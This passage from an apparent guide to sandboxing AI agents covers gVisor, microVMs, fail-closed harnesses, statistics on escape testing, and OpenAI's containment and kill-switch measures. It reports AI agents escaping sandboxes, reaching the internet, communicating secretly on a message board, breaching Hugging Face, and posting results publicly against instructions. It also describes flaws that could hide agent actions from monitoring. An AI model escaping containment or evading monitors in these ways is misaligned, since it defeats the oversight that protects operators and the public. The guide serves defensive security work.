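gVisor can look less isolated than an ordinary container when someone inspects it from inside. METR gives three examples: a program can create a new user namespace, it can write to a file that normally sends emergency commands to the kernel, and the system reports that no seccomp filter is active. gVisor emulates all of these. The command never reaches the host, and the namespace exists only within gVisor. The program needs no filter of its own because gVisor handles its system calls. METR's advice is to judge whether code reached the host, not whether a dangerous-looking interface is visible. For an ordinary container, the same three results would be a real cause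 for concern.

Finally, the team might test a different kind of sandbox from the one its work uses. METR's strict level normally uses AWS Nitro Sandboxes, but a task that needs a storage volume runs on gVisor instead, and the log records the reason. This is a reasonable substitute, but a check on a simple task wouldn't cover it. METR recommends a small trial run of the actual task, then checking what the sandbox is allowed to reach. That check is useful because an evaluator's list of allowed hosts replaces the task's own list, and METR's system drops any hosts missing from the evaluator's list without an error.

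### Refuse to start without a control

Even a correct check can be out of date by the next session. For example, an update might remove gVisor from one server. If the harness then falls back to an ordinary container, the agent works as usual and nobody has a reason to look for a problem. If it refuses to start instead, somebody gets an error and fixes the server.

METR's strict level works this way, and the system also rejects any sandbox setting that nobody has reviewed, so a software upgrade can't add an opening unnoticed. The program that launches the evaluation checks the settings first and gives helpful error messages, but METR assumes that hostile task code could bypass it. METR therefore relies on a second check in the cluster's control interface, which examines the final configuration of every sandbox before admitting it.

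Refusals can disrupt legitimate work. METR warns that its rules can block the clean-up of older workloads by rejecting routine updates to them, and it recommends testing the rules on representative jobs before enforcing them. For the support agent, a refusal means that emails wait for a person, but that delay is easy to accept when the alternative is exposing other customers' mail.

The refusal also needs a test. On a spare server, the team can remove gVisor and try to start a session, which should fail with an error and create no sandbox.

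### What a pass can establish

The checks in the table are good evidence of what the settings were when the checks ran, but they provide little evidence of whether someone could defeat the software that enforces those settings. To test this, a team needs people or models to attack the sandbox, and even many failed attacks leave a lot of uncertainty.

If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest escape probability *p* that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

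(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If *n* escape attempts all fail and *n* is large, the true escape rate *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n*. After 100 failed attempts, that is about 3%. In the earlier cost example, stronger isolation paid for itself if it prevented one escape per thousand hostile runs. Showing that escapes are rarer than that would take about 3,000 failed attempts by attackers as capable as the real ones. Even 3,000 attempts are too few if they all resemble each other.

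Tests of a model's behaviour have similar limits. According to OpenAI, fixed tests cover only known risks, and the results of adversarial audits depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. Such audits also don't show how often a problem occurs in real use. OpenAI considers tests, audits and observation of real work more convincing together than any one of them alone.

Outside evaluators may find flaws that a company's own testers miss, which is a reason for some caution when internal tests find none. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production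 safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

### Events that reopen the threat model

Some changes make an old answer unreliable even if every check still passes:

| Event | What to revisit |
|---|---|
| A more capable model | The attacker level, and any risk accepted for the old model |
| A larger token budget | The attacker level, because each session allows more attempts |
| A new tool or data source | Suppliers and reach |
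| A new tenant | Suppliers, and the consequence grade if there was only one tenant before |
| A new shared service | The drawing of what the code can reach, and the check between sandboxes |
| A published flaw in a trusted component | Whether a level 2 attacker can now escape |
| An alert that contradicts an assumption | That assumption and every choice that depends on it |

Alerts are the easiest of these to mishandle, because the person who sees one may not know which decisions depend on it. A team at OpenAI noticed agents' notes and forbidden internet access in late May, and responders let a related run continue after an alert in June. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the mirror's failure in July didn't know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. If a named person had been responsible for the assumption that agents couldn't communicate,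 the first team would have had someone to tell.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused model use in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could resume. A pause that wide is disruptive, but many jobs had relied on the same failed assumption.

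### Owners and expiry dates

Each assumption should have one owner, who has the authority to stop the work, and an expiry date. The date catches changes that nobody reported. How far away it should be depends on how quickly the assumption could become false. For the support agent, the entries might be:

| Assumption | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| The servers have all current security fixes | Infrastructure lead | After 7 days |
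| The proxy returns only the sender's account | Database lead | After 90 days, or when the proxy's code changes |
| An attacker who controls the agent can't find new flaws | Security lead | After 90 days, or when the model or its token budget changes |

An automatic check can renew the first entry every week. To renew the third, someone has to read the new model's published test results. If an owner doesn't renew an entry, the harness can treat it like a missing control and refuse to start new sessions.

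OpenAI also uses both dates and events to decide when to review its safety reports on models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company commits under EU rules to reconsider the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise them sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Six months is probably too long to wait before reviewing the third entry in the table, because Mythos Preview solved the hardest tasks in the Oxford and AISI container benchmark within two months of the benchmark's publication.

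### A model upgrade that changes the answer

Suppose the support agent's original language model could run an exploit attached to an email but couldn't find new flaws. The company placed the attacker at level 2 and the worst consequence at grade 3, so it needed a separate kernel and chose gVisor.

The company now wants to switch its agent to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates the model's cyber capability as Critical, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit new flaws on its own. Anyone can email the agent, so a stranger might be able to direct that ability through a successful prompt injection. OpenAI's safeguards should make this harder, but the company decides not to rely on them and raises the attacker level to 3.

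At level 3 and grade 3, the table specifies a minimal microVM with an independent network boundary. Every check still passes after the upgrade because the sandbox and its settings have not changed.

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model built for long tasks, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox. This one kept trying for an hour, got past the restrictions and posted its results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only in the company's internal chat. The existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited use.

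The support company could keep the old model for examining attachments and use Astra only to write replies, with no ability to run code. The attacker level for the sandbox would then stay at 2. If the company wants Astra to examine the attachments, it has to replace gVisor with a minimal microVM. It also has to limit each session to 15 minutes and a single email, because sessions currently stay open for a whole email conversation, which may last days. Finally, it has to move the network rules to a separate firewall, because they are currently on the server that runs the sandboxes, where escaped code could change them.

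To test the new firewall, an administrator logs in to the server, simulating code that has escaped to it, and tries to contact the team's test server and edit the firewall's rules. Both attempts should fail. The database proxy also needs a review, because a model that can find new flaws could look for them there without leaving the sandbox.

### OpenAI's measures in November 2026

OpenAI describes a much larger version of this process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and each model needs a safety review before moving from research to staff use and then to outside users.

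#### Continual containment testing

Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries, and contact agents that should be out of reach. These attacks test the assumptions that failed in July, and they become harder to withstand as the models improve. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and communicated between isolated tasks. The tests are therefore demanding enough to be useful, but they also show that a hardened virtual machine can fail against such models. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training.

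#### Halting within 35 seconds

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, OpenAI's central system for halting research jobs. Each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After a stop order, the software refuses the job's further requests. This can take up to 35 seconds because OpenAI temporarily stores approvals to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

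The check is in the software that runs the models because researchers' own code varies and changes often. In September, a run that was expected to stop automatically did not, which left staff unsure whether it should have stopped. Control Room doesn't depend on the job's code to carry out a command.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring system gives the order. In September, up to 18 minutes passed before a reviewer started looking at the alert, so faster detection would help more than removing the 35 seconds. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent performance results or the number of false alerts that stopped a job.

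OpenAI's detection has improved, at least for a known case. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, its new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI had used that incident to improve its monitors, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of attack would be.

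Stopping a model also doesn't reverse what it has done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an action may be complete before monitoring identifies a concern. It recommends reviewing any changes the agent made and not automatically retrying the blocked work. A team's plan for stopping a model should therefore include replacing exposed credentials and notifying anyone affected.

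#### Written safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally as thorough as a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls this standard an "aspirational north star" and admits that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

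OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A written case gives reviewers something specific to challenge, but its assumptions can still be false, as the September internet access showed. If each case lists its assumptions, staff can quickly find the other jobs that rely on an assumption that has failed.
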